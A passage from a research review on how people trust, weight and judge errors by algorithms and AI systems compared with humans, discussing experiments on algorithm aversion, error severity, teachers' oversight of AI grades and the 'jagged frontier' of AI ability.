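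Logg and colleagues' results don't contradict those of Dietvorst and colleagues, because Logg and colleagues' participants received no feedback about the algorithm's accuracy. When Logg and colleagues reran the airline task without practice rounds, 66% of participants chose the algorithm over themselves and 88% chose it over another participant. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, too, people who had not seen the model perform chose it at least half the time. Together, the papers undermine the claim that people dislike algorithms in general, which others have attributed to Dietvorst and colleagues, though they never made it.

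People can prefer an algorithm's advice and still rely on it too little. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that the algorithm's advice drew on 314 people's estimates, while the human advice came from one person. Participants gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 34% and the person's advice 24%. By Logg and colleagues' standard, the right weights were 100% and 50%, so participants underused the algorithm's advice by more. National security professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, and their forecasts were less accurate than lay people's when the advice came from an algorithm.

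A test of whether visible errors reverse the preference needs advisers labelled as human and as software, and a group that has seen the adviser's record. Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020) ran such a test in *Watch Me Improve* with 452 online participants, who played a call-centre manager forecasting the number of calls on a given day. They made eight practice forecasts and then a paid one, which they could revise after seeing advice from an "industry expert" or "prediction software". Some had also seen the adviser's forecasts during practice. The adviser's error stayed around 5.5% for some of this group and fell from 12% to 4.5% over the eight rounds for the others. The software and the expert gave the same forecasts.

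| What participants had seen of the adviser | Weight on expert's advice | Weight on software's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58% | 75% |
| Errors that did not shrink | 64% | 40% |
| Errors that shrank | 55% | 64% |

The 17-point advantage of the unseen software was not statistically significant. Software whose errors did not shrink received significantly less weight than unseen software, which fits Dietvorst and colleagues' finding. The evidence that people then preferred the human is weaker. The gap between 64% and 40% was only marginally significant (p < 0.1), although the gap's reversal between unseen and familiar advisers was significant at the 5% level. Berger and colleagues also kept weights below 0 and above 100%, which Logg and colleagues had capped, so a few extreme revisions could have moved these averages.

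The fall from 75% to 40% was also partly justified. Berger and colleagues gave the adviser about the same average error as people in a pretest. If the adviser's errors were independent of the participant's, the best weight on its advice would have been about 50%. By that measure, participants who had not seen the software's record relied on its advice too much, and those who had seen it err without improving relied on it too little, though by a smaller margin.

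Participants gave significantly more weight to the software that improved than to the software that didn't, even though the improving software had a higher average error (6.3% against 5.5%) and had made the largest single error that anyone saw. This doesn't fit a simple account in which each visible error reduces trust. Participants may have been extrapolating from the improvement, which was sensible, since the improving software was as accurate as the other by the last practice round.

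In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people rated humans better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. People who think a model cannot learn have reason to treat its errors as permanent. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) argue that people trust an algorithm more when they see its errors as chances for it to learn. *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI* (Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 905 participants, covering tattoo design and other fields, in which the preference for humans over AI shrank when both improved. A user who sees an AI's mistake may therefore react differently if the developer is known for fixing such mistakes.

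### Failures to find aversion

In *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?* (2025), Schultze and Darrah noted that most studies of advice-taking find either algorithm appreciation or no difference. They suspected that few of these studies gave participants enough information to see that the algorithm was good but imperfect. They therefore ran a preregistered experiment designed to produce aversion, but found appreciation instead.

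*Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems* (Darrah, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) reported the same result from two preregistered studies. Participants saw feedback showing that the algorithm was good but not perfect, and still discounted its advice less than identical advice from a person. They gave combined human and algorithmic advice no more weight than advice from the algorithm alone. The 2025 experiment may be one of these two studies, since the authors and designs overlap. In that case, only two separate studies failed to find aversion. The 2025 and 2026 accounts are both conference abstracts without effect sizes, so it is hard to judge how strong the preference was.

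Another difference is that Dietvorst and colleagues compared people who had seen the model perform with people who had not, while Schultze, Darrah and their colleagues compared an algorithm with a person. For example, feedback could reduce the weight people give an algorithm's advice from 70% to 50%, which is still more than the 40% they give a human adviser's. Visible errors would then have lowered reliance on the algorithm without making people prefer a human. The abstracts describe no group that went without feedback, so they cannot rule this out.

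*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) also found no aversion in an experiment with 349 people in the UK. Participants judged whether each of five answers to economics questions was correct, and three were. Antoniou told some participants that economists had written the answers, told others that AI chatbots had, and gave the rest no source. Participants endorsed about the same number of answers whichever source they believed had written them. But the test that established equivalence for questions with objective answers allowed a difference of up to 1.5 on a scale from −5 to +5, so it could have missed a small bias. The result is evidence against a general dislike of AI answers, but because participants received no feedback until the end, it cannot show how people respond to an AI after learning that it was wrong.

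Pooled evidence suggests that people prefer AI in some cases and humans in others. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes a 2025 meta-analysis of 163 studies, in which Lu and seven co-authors concluded that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment, and otherwise prefer humans. If so, people should prefer an algorithm for forecasting airline passenger numbers until they see enough errors to doubt that it is more capable. However, the meta-analysis covers preferences in general, and most of the studies behind such comparisons cannot isolate the effect of a visible error.

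### One judge for every round

Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments measured which forecaster people chose, which can differ from the weight of advice in how large a change in trust it shows. Suppose a participant would give a model 60% of the weight before seeing its record and 45% afterwards. If the participant has to pick either the model or a person, and picks the one they give more weight, they switch from the model to the person. An experimenter who measures choices records a complete loss of reliance, while one who measures weights records a drop of 15 points. If the weight had instead fallen from 95% to 55%, the participant would have chosen the model both times, and the experimenter measuring choices would have recorded no change.

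The share of people who choose the model therefore measures how many prefer it to the other forecaster, and how far that share falls depends heavily on how many people were close to switching before they saw the model err. The fall from 64% to 24% in the admissions task does not necessarily mean that trust fell by 40 points, and people might still have used the model's forecasts as advice if they had been free to.

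A single choice also depends on more than beliefs about accuracy. Participants had to give up their own judgement for all ten admissions forecasts, including any for which they felt sure the model was wrong, whereas people who weigh advice can still use their own judgement. Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz, in *Not So Averse After All*, replaced the usual all-or-nothing measure in their study of managerial forecasting because it makes participants abandon their personal forecasts.

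When people choose between an algorithm's forecasts and their own, overconfidence in themselves can also look like distrust of algorithms. Experiments avoid this problem when they give people identical advice labeled as either human or automated. In *Understanding algorithm aversion*, for example, Prahl and Van Swol did not find that people generally use human advice more than automated advice.

Yet the all-or-nothing choice resembles some real decisions more closely than the weight of advice does. A hospital deciding whether to install a diagnostic system, or a firm deciding whether to keep its forecasting software, may have to accept or reject the system entirely. Small changes in trust can then have large consequences, because anyone who rejects the system loses all the benefit of its advice. Users of a drafting assistant are closer to the participants who weighed advice, because they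 can keep some of the draft and rewrite the rest.

Participants who had to commit to a forecaster for ten rounds also received no feedback on those rounds, so they couldn't find out that they had chosen the worse one. In *Reducing algorithm aversion through experience*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021) gave participants feedback after every round. These participants forecast whether a share price would rise or fall in each of 40 rounds, with help available from an algorithm. They became better at judging their own ability, and their aversion to the algorithm decreased even though it was wrong in about three rounds out of ten.

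## Experiments that compare the same mistake by a person and by a machine

In many of the forecasting experiments, the model and the person made different errors, so participants who preferred one may have been reacting to the errors rather than to who made them. A simpler design keeps the mistake the same and changes only who supposedly made it. For example, half the participants might read that a colleague counted 23 items on a list of 24, and the other half that an AI assistant did. Because participants are assigned to the two versions at random, a reliable difference between the groups' ratings must come from whether they read that a colleague or an AI made the mistake.

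This design isolates how people judge a mistake, but it leaves out most of what they do afterwards. Participants usually read a short story about strangers. They have no history with whoever made the mistake, lose nothing by judging badly, and don't have to check the next piece of work. They also learn from the story that something went wrong, whereas a real overseer would have to notice the mistake themselves.

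Knowing whether a person or a machine made a mistake can also help people judge whether it will recur. A loan officer who wrongly rejects an applicant may have misread one line, while software that does so will probably reject the next applicant with the same details. Judging the machine more harshly for the same mistake is therefore not necessarily a bias.

### Admissions officers and loudspeakers

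*Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) reports two such experiments, run online with 1,199 people in the United States. In the first, 594 participants read about a test in which either a human admissions officer or an algorithm reviewed 100 old college applications to identify the 30 students who had failed to graduate, and missed 16 of them. In the second, 605 participants read that either a human analyst or an algorithm had missed 12 of 30 defective loudspeakers. These errors were made in formal tests and are more serious than a miscounted list.

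Tariq and colleagues suspected that people judge algorithms harshly partly because algorithms are usually the new method, so they also varied which method was established. In the story, the established method had been in place for ten years, 85% of the field used it, and the organisation depended on it. Either the established method or the alternative could fail the test.

Participants rated how serious the mistake was and how concerned they were about continued use of the method that made it, both on scales from 1 to 6. Tariq and colleagues averaged the two ratings. Participants also recommended using either humans or algorithms in the future. The last two columns of the table show how many recommended the method that had just failed.

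| Scenario and established method | Severity of algorithm's mistake | Severity of human's mistake | Recommended the failed algorithm | Recommended the failed human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, humans established | 5.01 | 4.23 | 10.8% | 55.5% |
| Admissions, algorithms established | 4.91 | 4.60 | 19.3% | 18.0% |
| Loudspeakers, humans established | 5.36 | 4.68 | 6.0% | 48.3% |
| Loudspeakers, algorithms established | 5.16 | 4.93 | 30.7% | 7.2% |

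In the admissions study, participants rated the algorithm's mistake 0.78 points (about 0.7 standard deviations) more severe than the human's when humans were the established judges, and 0.31 points more severe when algorithms were. The difference shrank mostly because ratings of the human's mistake rose from 4.23 to 4.60, while ratings of the algorithm's fell only from 5.01 to 4.91. In the loudspeaker study, the two ratings moved by similar amounts. Participants rated the algorithm's mistake as more severe in all four comparisons.

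The recommendations changed much more. When algorithms were the established method, participants were about as likely to recommend a failed algorithm as a failed admissions officer, and over four times as likely to recommend a failed algorithm as a failed loudspeaker analyst. People can evidently consider a machine's mistake worse than a person's and still want to keep the machine.

However, the recommendations are weak evidence about how people react to mistakes, because every participant read about a mistake. Suppose that 72% of people would have recommended human admissions officers before hearing of any test. If a human's failure lowered that share by 17 points, 55% would recommend the failed human. If an algorithm's failure raised it by 17 points, to 89%, the other 11% would recommend the failed algorithm. These figures nearly match the first row, even though people in this example react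 equally strongly to both mistakes. Without a group that read about no mistake, it is impossible to tell whether people reacted more strongly to the algorithm's failure.

Tariq and colleagues also asked a separate question about whether to retain a method, which has a similar problem. They asked only about the established method, and reversed the answers when the alternative had failed. Anyone who prefers to leave things as they are would therefore appear to forgive the established method's mistakes. In the human version, the question also named an employee, Jordan Taylor, and people may hesitate to dismiss a person for reasons that don't apply to software.

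Two experiments tested more directly whether people punish a machine's mistakes more or just like the machine less. *Trust in hybrid human‐automated decision‐support* (2023) reports on 170 and 154 participants who considered support from a human, an automated system or both together for decisions about personnel selection or bonus payments. Some of them saw a preselection made up mainly of men, which suggested unfair bias. Participants trusted fully automated decisions less than the others, but their reaction to the apparent bias did not depend on who or what had produced it.

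### Less blame, but more readiness to replace

*To err is human, not algorithmic* (Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, 2021) asked participants to read about John, who was wrongly turned down for a job or a mortgage by either a human or an algorithm. They then answered questions about blame, forgiveness and what should happen next, on scales from 1 to 5. The main analysis covered 709 people.

| Response to the mistake | Algorithm | Human |
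|---|---|---|
| The mistake is acceptable | 2.59 | 2.81 |
| Negative emotions | 3.21 | 3.04 |
| Blame | 3.38 | 3.81 |
| Accountability | 3.23 | 3.85 |
| Forgiveness | 2.47 | 2.75 |
| Should be improved or trained | 4.64 | 4.17 |
| Should be dropped or fired | 3.38 | 2.44 |
| Nothing can be done | 1.70 | 2.12 |

All these differences were statistically significant. Participants found the algorithm's mistake less acceptable but blamed the algorithm less for it, so they were harsher on it in only some respects. The largest difference was in whether to get rid of the person or algorithm that had made the mistake, although firing a person is a more serious step than switching off a program. Participants were about equally willing to keep using the company in either case.

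Renier and colleagues also varied how badly the mistake affected John. Severity slightly affected how acceptable the mistake seemed and how participants felt, but it did not significantly change the difference between their reactions to the algorithm and to the human. The one exception was that participants were less inclined to recommend training for a human whose mistake had serious consequences. This suggests that people distinguish between machine and human mistakes even when little is at stake, at least when they read about the mistake in a story.

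### Why a machine's mistake might look worse

One common explanation is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect, so any mistake shocks them. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, found that students at first considered an automated aid trustworthy, but came to distrust even a reliable one after seeing it err, unless they learned why it might err. Madhavan and Wiegmann later wrote that people expect machines to be perfect and humans to be fallible. An experiment by Prahl and Van Swol, as described by Renier and colleagues, fits this explanation. Participants made 14 forecasts about hospital operations with advice from a person or a computer. The advice was good until the sixth round, when everyone got the same bad advice. Participants then reduced their use of the computer's advice more than their use of the person's.

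If high expectations cause the harsh reaction, lower expectations should soften it. Renier and colleagues told some participants that the algorithm generally performed better than humans, and told others that it performed equally well. The two groups found its mistake about equally acceptable and reported similar emotions. This is evidence against the explanation, but it isn't decisive, because a sentence in a story may do little to change what people expect of machines, and the analysis excluded 258 people who answered questions about that sentence incorrectly.

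Another result fits less easily with the idea that people expect algorithms to be perfect. Reich and colleagues asked 300 people to choose between a psychologist's and an algorithm's evaluation of someone's personality, and offered them a chance at a $1 bonus for picking the accurate one. When participants knew nothing about the algorithm's record, 26.7% chose it. When they read that 80% of its evaluations had been correct and 20% incorrect, 50.5% chose it. If they had expected near perfection, learning that one evaluation in five was wrong should have made them less likely to choose the algorithm. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' admissions task did not expect perfection either, since those who had seen no results guessed that under half of the model's forecasts would be close.

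People may expect near perfection only in tasks they regard as mechanical. A user who asks software to count the items on a packing list probably assumes the count will be right, while someone who asks it to judge a stranger's character may assume very little. That would help explain the conflicting evidence that Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023) note in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*.

A different explanation is that people think machines cannot learn from their mistakes. Reich and colleagues tested this explanation in seven preregistered studies. In one, 200 people read that either a psychologist or an algorithm judged personality traits correctly 80% of the time. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the psychologist's ability to learn from mistakes at 5.77 and the algorithm's at 4.48. They also trusted the psychologist slightly more (4.99 versus 4.62). A statistical analysis linked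 the difference in trust to the difference in perceived learning, but participants rated trust first, so their beliefs about learning may partly have been a way to justify that rating.

Another of the studies is more convincing because it varied whether people saw evidence of learning. Some of its 400 participants saw only the 80% success rate. Others read that the success rate had been 60% for the first three months, 70% for the first six months and 80% for the first year. The improving record raised trust in the algorithm from 4.48 to 5.00. That was about the same as trust in the psychologist, which was 4.96 without the evidence of improvement and 4.97 with it. In the bonus experiment, where people chose between the two, the improving record raised the share who chose the algorithm from 50.5% to 66.3%.

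Some of this extra trust was reasonable whatever participants believed about machines. If the percentages were cumulative and the workload was steady, 70% over the first half-year and 80% over the whole year imply 90% in the second half. Participants who saw the improving record therefore had reason to expect better performance than those who saw only the 80%. But the same record did not increase trust in the psychologist, which suggests that participants had already assumed a person would improve.

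The machine's label alone also affected people's choices. Reich and colleagues offered 200 people a choice between their own estimate of an artwork's quality and a machine's. The machine was chosen by 43.6% of people when it was called an "algorithm" and by 66.7% when it was called a "machine learning algorithm". The longer label may suggest that the machine learns, or it may just sound more advanced. In the last study, on art selection, the benefit of an improving record did not depend on the stakes. However, "high stakes" meant a one-in-ten chance of receiving a poster of the chosen work, so this result is weak evidence about decisions that could do real harm.

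Reich and colleagues' findings seem to conflict with those of Renier and colleagues. Renier and colleagues' participants were more likely to want the algorithm improved than the human trained, and less likely to think nothing could be done. Both could be true if people believe that an algorithm cannot correct itself but an engineer can correct it. In that case, a user's reaction to a mistake would depend partly on whether anyone seems likely to fix it.

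People may also assume that a machine's mistakes are systematic, so that one mistake implies many others like it. This is correct for a program that always gives the same output for the same input, and a mistake by such a program justifies more concern than a person's one-off slip. The inference is weaker for current chatbots, which can give different answers to the same question, though they can still have consistent weaknesses. None of these experiments separates this explanation from the belief that machines don't learn, which would also lead people to expect repeated mistakes. Researchers could separate the two by telling participants that a system never learns but that its mistake was a random fault that would not recur.

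Tariq and colleagues attribute the harsher judgement to an aversion to whichever option is the alternative to the established method. Making algorithms the established method removed about 60% of the difference in severity ratings in the admissions study and two-thirds in the loudspeaker study, so novelty may explain much, but not all, of the harsher judgement. However, their description of the established method also implied that it worked, since few organisations keep an unreliable method for ten years. A long record is a good reason not to overreact to one failed test, as with the experienced user who has seen hundreds of correct answers. Tariq and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have assumed the established method performed better or would be costly to replace. They did not vary performance or replacement cost separately, and they did not preregister the studies.

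These explanations are compatible, and different ones may apply to different systems. For example, as AI becomes the usual way to draft contracts, users may forgive its mistakes more readily even if they still think it cannot learn from them.

### When the reviewer has to find the mistake

Participants in these experiments knew that a mistake had occurred. A supervisor has to find the mistake first, and labelling the work as a person's or a machine's can affect this step differently from how it affects reactions to a known mistake. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 1,339 teachers across Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI grader. A list marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect. For some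 teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the proposed grade was too harsh. For others, only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the proposed grade was too lenient. The teachers then entered the grade they thought the work deserved.

The main outcome was the absolute distance between the teacher's grade and the fair grade:

grading fairness gap = |teacher's grade − fair grade|

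A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3, and one who corrected it fully had a gap of 0.

| Proposed grade | Average gap, colleague's grade | Average gap, AI's grade | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the proposed grade was too harsh, the gap was 22% larger under the AI label. That figure is the adjusted difference of 0.30 points divided by the average gap under the human label. The unadjusted difference is 0.20 points, or 14%. Goulas and colleagues adjusted for teachers' characteristics, subjects and counties. Such adjustments should make little difference on average in a randomised experiment, so the 22% is best treated as approximate.

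Goulas and colleagues sometimes describe teachers as less likely to adjust the AI's harsh grades, but their main outcome measures how far the final grades were from fair, not how many teachers spotted the error. The 22% figure therefore does not mean that teachers missed 22% more errors. An average gap of 1.38 could arise if 54% of teachers corrected the grade to 8 and the rest left it at 5, or if every teacher raised it to about 6.6.

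Judging by the averages, when the grade was too harsh, teachers removed about 54% of the three-point error if it was attributed to a colleague and 47% if it was attributed to the AI. When the grade was too lenient, they removed only about 36% and 40%, respectively. Under both labels, they left much of the error in place, even though the list marked every answer for them. The share they left uncorrected was larger than the effect of the label.

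The label made no significant difference for lenient grades, but the estimate is so imprecise that its confidence interval includes the 0.30-point effect found for harsh grades. However, a combined analysis found that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient grades, so the direction of the error probably matters.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh grade makes an AI look competent. They attribute 73% of the effect to how able the teachers thought the grader was and 47% to how responsible. These shares add up to more than 100% because they overlap. The explanation fits poorly with the teachers' ratings, because teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both cases, though by a smaller margin when the grade was harsh. The teachers also gave these ratings after grading, so the analysis cannot establish what caused what.

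Teachers deferred to the AI even though they were, on average, mildly opposed to AI grading. On a scale from −5 to +5, their willingness to let AI grade averaged −1.03, and their rating of how ethical it was averaged −1.33. The effect on harsh grades was significant among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, those in the humanities and those who considered themselves good with technology, but not among their counterparts. The comparisons between groups are too uncertain to show that technical confidence makes someone a worse supervisor.

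These teachers seem to have treated the machine's mistake more gently than the participants in the story experiments did. But the two kinds of experiment measure different things. Someone may condemn an AI's obvious mistake more strongly than a person's, yet be slower to decide that the AI's output is a mistake. Harsh judgement of known errors is therefore poor evidence that a supervisor will correct new ones.

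The experiment cannot show whether the AI label made teachers worse at telling wrong grades from right ones, because every proposed grade was wrong. Teachers may have been more willing to accept any harsh grade from an AI, including a correct one. Each teacher reviewed only one exercise, in a survey that took a median of about seven minutes and paid nothing for accuracy.

### When AI exposes a person's mistake

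AI can also find the error. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people play students planning their courses with a human adviser. In some versions, the student picked an invalid course and the adviser failed to notice at first. Then either the adviser found the problem in a rule book, an AI assistant found it at the adviser's request, or an AI monitoring the adviser flagged it automatically. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule, and none could check the advice independently.

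The mistake lowered trust in the human adviser on every measure, including perceived expertise, integrity and goodwill, and made people less willing to use the adviser again. So people penalise a human's mistake even when it is corrected before it does any harm. The AI gained no significant trust for catching the mistake, and how it was involved made no significant difference to trust in the adviser, the AI or the two as a team.

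Participants may already have expected the assistant to recognise an invalid course, so that seeing it do so barely changed their opinion. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest gain, since only 109 participants rated the AI. Because the AI was right every time it intervened, the experiment did not test whether people would have judged it as severely as the adviser if it had missed the invalid course itself.

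## Experiments that vary whether the error falls on an easy or a hard task

If people judge an AI the way they judge each other, they should lose more trust in it when it fails at an easy task, such as counting the items on a packing list, than when it fails at a hard one, such as drafting a liability clause. Several experiments have tested this by varying whether the AI's errors fall on easy or hard tasks. Errors on easy tasks usually reduce trust more, but the difference is often modest, and part of it arises because people miss more of the errors on hard tasks.

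In two early experiments, published in 2006, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson had participants search for targets with help from an automated aid. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets either on easy trials or on difficult ones. In the second, it erred either on difficult trials alone or on both easy and difficult ones, and its errors were either misses or false alarms. In both experiments, participants whose aid erred on easy trials trusted it less than those whose aid erred only on difficult ones, and they disagreed with it more on the difficult trials. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

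In the first experiment, the aid that missed easy targets missed none of the difficult ones, yet participants contradicted it on difficult trials more often than they contradicted an aid that did miss difficult targets. They also reported targets on weaker evidence (a lower decision criterion) and performed worse overall. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, cites the same work for the finding that people underestimate the reliability of detectors that fail on images people find easy.

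### From one failure to the next task

A chatbot may count a list and then draft a contract, so its user has to judge how much a failure on one task should lower expectations for another, unlike the user of an aid that only searches for targets. Dreyfuss and Raux's Ability Model predicts that failure on an easy task should lower expectations more than failure on a hard one, and they tested this with their school mathematics problems. They asked 911 people to predict how ChatGPT 3.5 had done on ten of the problems, and 222 others to predict how a randomly chosen person had done. Participants first tried each problem themselves, which gave them a sense of its difficulty.

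Participants expected ChatGPT to struggle with the same problems as people. On average, they gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest, although it solved roughly 80% at every level. Estimates for a person fell from 85% to 30%. The estimates for ChatGPT may have fallen less mostly because participants thought it was more capable, since the estimates from the most optimistic tenth of those who predicted a person's results fell by nearly the same amount. Many participants also expected ChatGPT to be perfect, at least in mathematics, where 43% of the estimates for it were exactly 100%, compared with 14% of those for a person.

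In the next stage, participants estimated the chance of success on one very hard problem. They then saw a success or a failure on a different problem, which was either very easy or very hard, and revised their estimate. Dreyfuss and Raux included a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer because some of its mistakes were hard to believe.

As the model predicts, confidence fell more after an easy failure than after a hard one, but the difference was small. Measured by the percentage of people who get a problem wrong, the hard problems in the failure groups were 68 points more difficult than the easy ones. Each point of difficulty reduced the loss of confidence in ChatGPT by 0.076 points, so confidence in ChatGPT fell about 5 points more after an easy failure. The same calculation gives about 11 points for a person. The difference between 5 and 11 is within sampling error, but it gives no reason to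 think that people are especially harsh on a machine that fails an easy problem.

Difficulty mattered more for successes than for failures. When ChatGPT solved a very hard problem, confidence in it rose about 13 points more than when it solved a very easy one. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest this may be partly because participants were always predicting how ChatGPT would do on a hard problem. Success on a hard problem was a good sign about its ability and also came from a similar task, while failure on an easy problem was a bad sign about its ability but came from a less similar task.

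Newer models have long since replaced ChatGPT 3.5, and its scores don't show what current models can do. The finding is about how people reason from a mistake, so it could hold for any model whose failures don't match what people find difficult. However, people who now use AI every day may reason differently from participants recruited in 2023.

These participants always moved from one mathematics problem to another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law and literature to logic puzzles. A participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then change the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates.

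To find pairs of questions where the answer to one would change what people expected on the other, Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict these changes. Across 10,000 random pairs, the model predicted an average 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Both figures may be too high, because the training data contained extra pairs that seemed likely to change people's beliefs. But they suggest that errors change people's expectations on other tasks more often than successes do. In one example, a wrong answer to a basic question about colour would probably change what people expected on a complex chemistry question, while a right answer probably would not. Even so, many users who catch an assistant miscounting a packing list may not connect the error with its work on contracts.

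A correct answer can also mislead people. Some of Vafa and colleagues' participants saw Llama-2, a model released in 2023, calculate an economic quantity correctly. They became more confident that it could solve a basic arithmetic problem, which it then got wrong. Vafa and colleagues also scored eight models on how well their answers matched the expectations that people would form from a single answer. GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) when a user needed only 50% confidence to rely on a model, but lowest (0.379) when the user needed 99%, just behind much weaker models such as Alpaca (0.392). The gap at 99% is tiny and these models are old, but Vafa and colleagues' suggested explanation is plausible: a more capable model gives people more reason to be confident in it, including about things it cannot do.

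### Paying to use an AI with a jagged frontier

Researchers say that AI has a "jagged frontier" because it may fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a 2023 study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which highly trained consultants became less productive with GPT-4 when they misjudged whether it could do a task.

A user who gets enough feedback might learn which tasks the AI does well and which it does badly. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 117 people and two sets of problems, labelled blue and green. The success rates were the same as in the earlier example of the firm, so people did better than the AI on blue problems and much worse on green ones. In each of 60 rounds, participants saw a problem, assigned it to either a person or the AI, and learned whether their choice had succeeded. They then decided who should handle ten more problems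 of each colour. For about half of the participants, the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot. For the rest, it was a neutral "black box".

| Final decision | Humanlike AI | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| AI for all problems | 34% | 15% |
| AI for green, people for blue (the best choice) | 55% | 73% |
| Anything else | 11% | 12% |

Participants who fully assumed that the AI finds the same tasks hard as people do would not have chosen the best split, but most participants in both groups chose it. This suggests that people can learn an uneven pattern in what an AI does well when someone has already sorted the tasks into two kinds and they see the result of every choice. Users of a drafting assistant don't have their tasks sorted for them, and they don't see the result of every choice.

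Dreyfuss and Raux attribute the difference between the groups to weaker projection with the black box. But people may also have found a nameless box less appealing, which alone could have reduced the share who gave it everything. Weaker projection should also have made people less likely to reject the AI entirely, yet the last row of the table, which includes those who rejected it, hardly differs between the groups. This is only weak evidence against the projection explanation, because Dreyfuss and Raux had chosen success rates that made overuse the likely mistake, and few people had reason to reject the AI.

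*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) varied whether an AI tool's errors fell on easy or hard tasks, in a preregistered experiment with 577 adults in the United States. Participants watched the tool make ten attempts to turn written prompts into diagrams. One, three or five attempts failed, and the failures fell on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants predicted each result, earning $0.10 for each correct prediction, and then saw a summary.

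Participants then bid to use the tool on a series of new diagrams, each worth $0.50 if it came out right. For each diagram, the computer drew a random price. Anyone whose bid was at least that high paid that price rather than their bid, and wrote a prompt for the tool. Under these rules, participants do best by bidding exactly what the opportunity is worth to them.

More errors lowered the bids, but by much less than they lowered the average payoff. A risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average payoff, would value a $0.50 prize at $0.45 if the tool succeeds 90% of the time. The second column of figures shows this value for each error rate.

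| Failures in ten attempts | Average bid | Risk-neutral bid if the user's prompts always work | If they work 60% of the time | If the user also starts out confident in the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 | $0.27 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 | $0.21 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 | $0.15 | $0.21 |

The demonstrations used someone else's prompts, but success now depended on the participant's own. Someone who expected their prompts to work only 60% of the time should have bid 60% as much. That accounts for the low bid after one failure, but it makes the other two bids look too high. Without this adjustment, participants appear to have badly undervalued the tool when it rarely failed and barely reacted when it failed often.

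Prior beliefs can account for the rest. If participants first believed that the tool succeeds 90% of the time, and held this belief as firmly as if they had already watched ten attempts, their estimates after the demonstrations would be 90%, 80% and 70%. This gives the last column and matches the average bids. Other combinations of beliefs would fit too, and risk aversion may have played a part. The gap between $0.27 and $0.45 therefore does not by itself show an irrational aversion to AI, nor does the small drop after more failures show that people ignored the failures.

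The average bid was similar whether the tool failed on simple diagrams ($0.23) or complex ones ($0.25). The estimated difference was about one cent before rounding and was not significant (p = 0.16). Failures on simple diagrams also did not matter more when there were several of them. Anthis and colleagues had predicted otherwise, and they concluded that people were not averse to jaggedness in this setting.

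Two other results complicate that conclusion. In a questionnaire about how useful they expected AI to be, participants who had seen easy failures lowered their ratings slightly more than the others did (one-sided p = 0.036, or about 0.07 two-sided). Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five easy failures bid significantly less than those who saw five hard ones. Anthis and colleagues found this second result in an exploratory analysis, but it remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. It fits Dreyfuss and Raux's account of projection, in which people rely more on how hard tasks are for humans when they know less about which tasks are hard for an AI.

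Average bids could also have hidden a sensible response. A participant who noticed that the tool failed only on simple diagrams might have bid little for simple ones and more for complex ones, and had the same average as someone who saw the opposite pattern.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that reactions to a jagged frontier depend on *alignment*, which is how well the pattern of errors matches what the user expected, and *clarity*, which is how sure the user is about what the tool can do. A calculator's very uneven abilities don't bother people, because everyone knows it can't hold a conversation. In the diagram experiment, failures on the five simplest diagrams were unexpected but formed a clear pattern. Anthis and colleagues propose repeating the experiment with errors that follow an inconspicuous feature, such as an unusual character in a label, or no pattern at all. They expect such errors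 to reduce reliance more than errors on the simplest diagrams did. Users of real assistants probably face errors closer to these, since few could say what an assistant's mistakes have in common.

### An obvious error is not always an error on an easy task

An error on an easy task is often obvious, because someone who could do the task can usually see that the answer is wrong. Researchers who compare errors on easy and hard tasks may therefore be comparing errors that people see with errors that people miss. But a hard task can also contain an obvious error, such as the wrong client's name in an intricate contract, and an error on an easy task can go unnoticed, such as a total of 23 for a list of 24 items that the user never counts.

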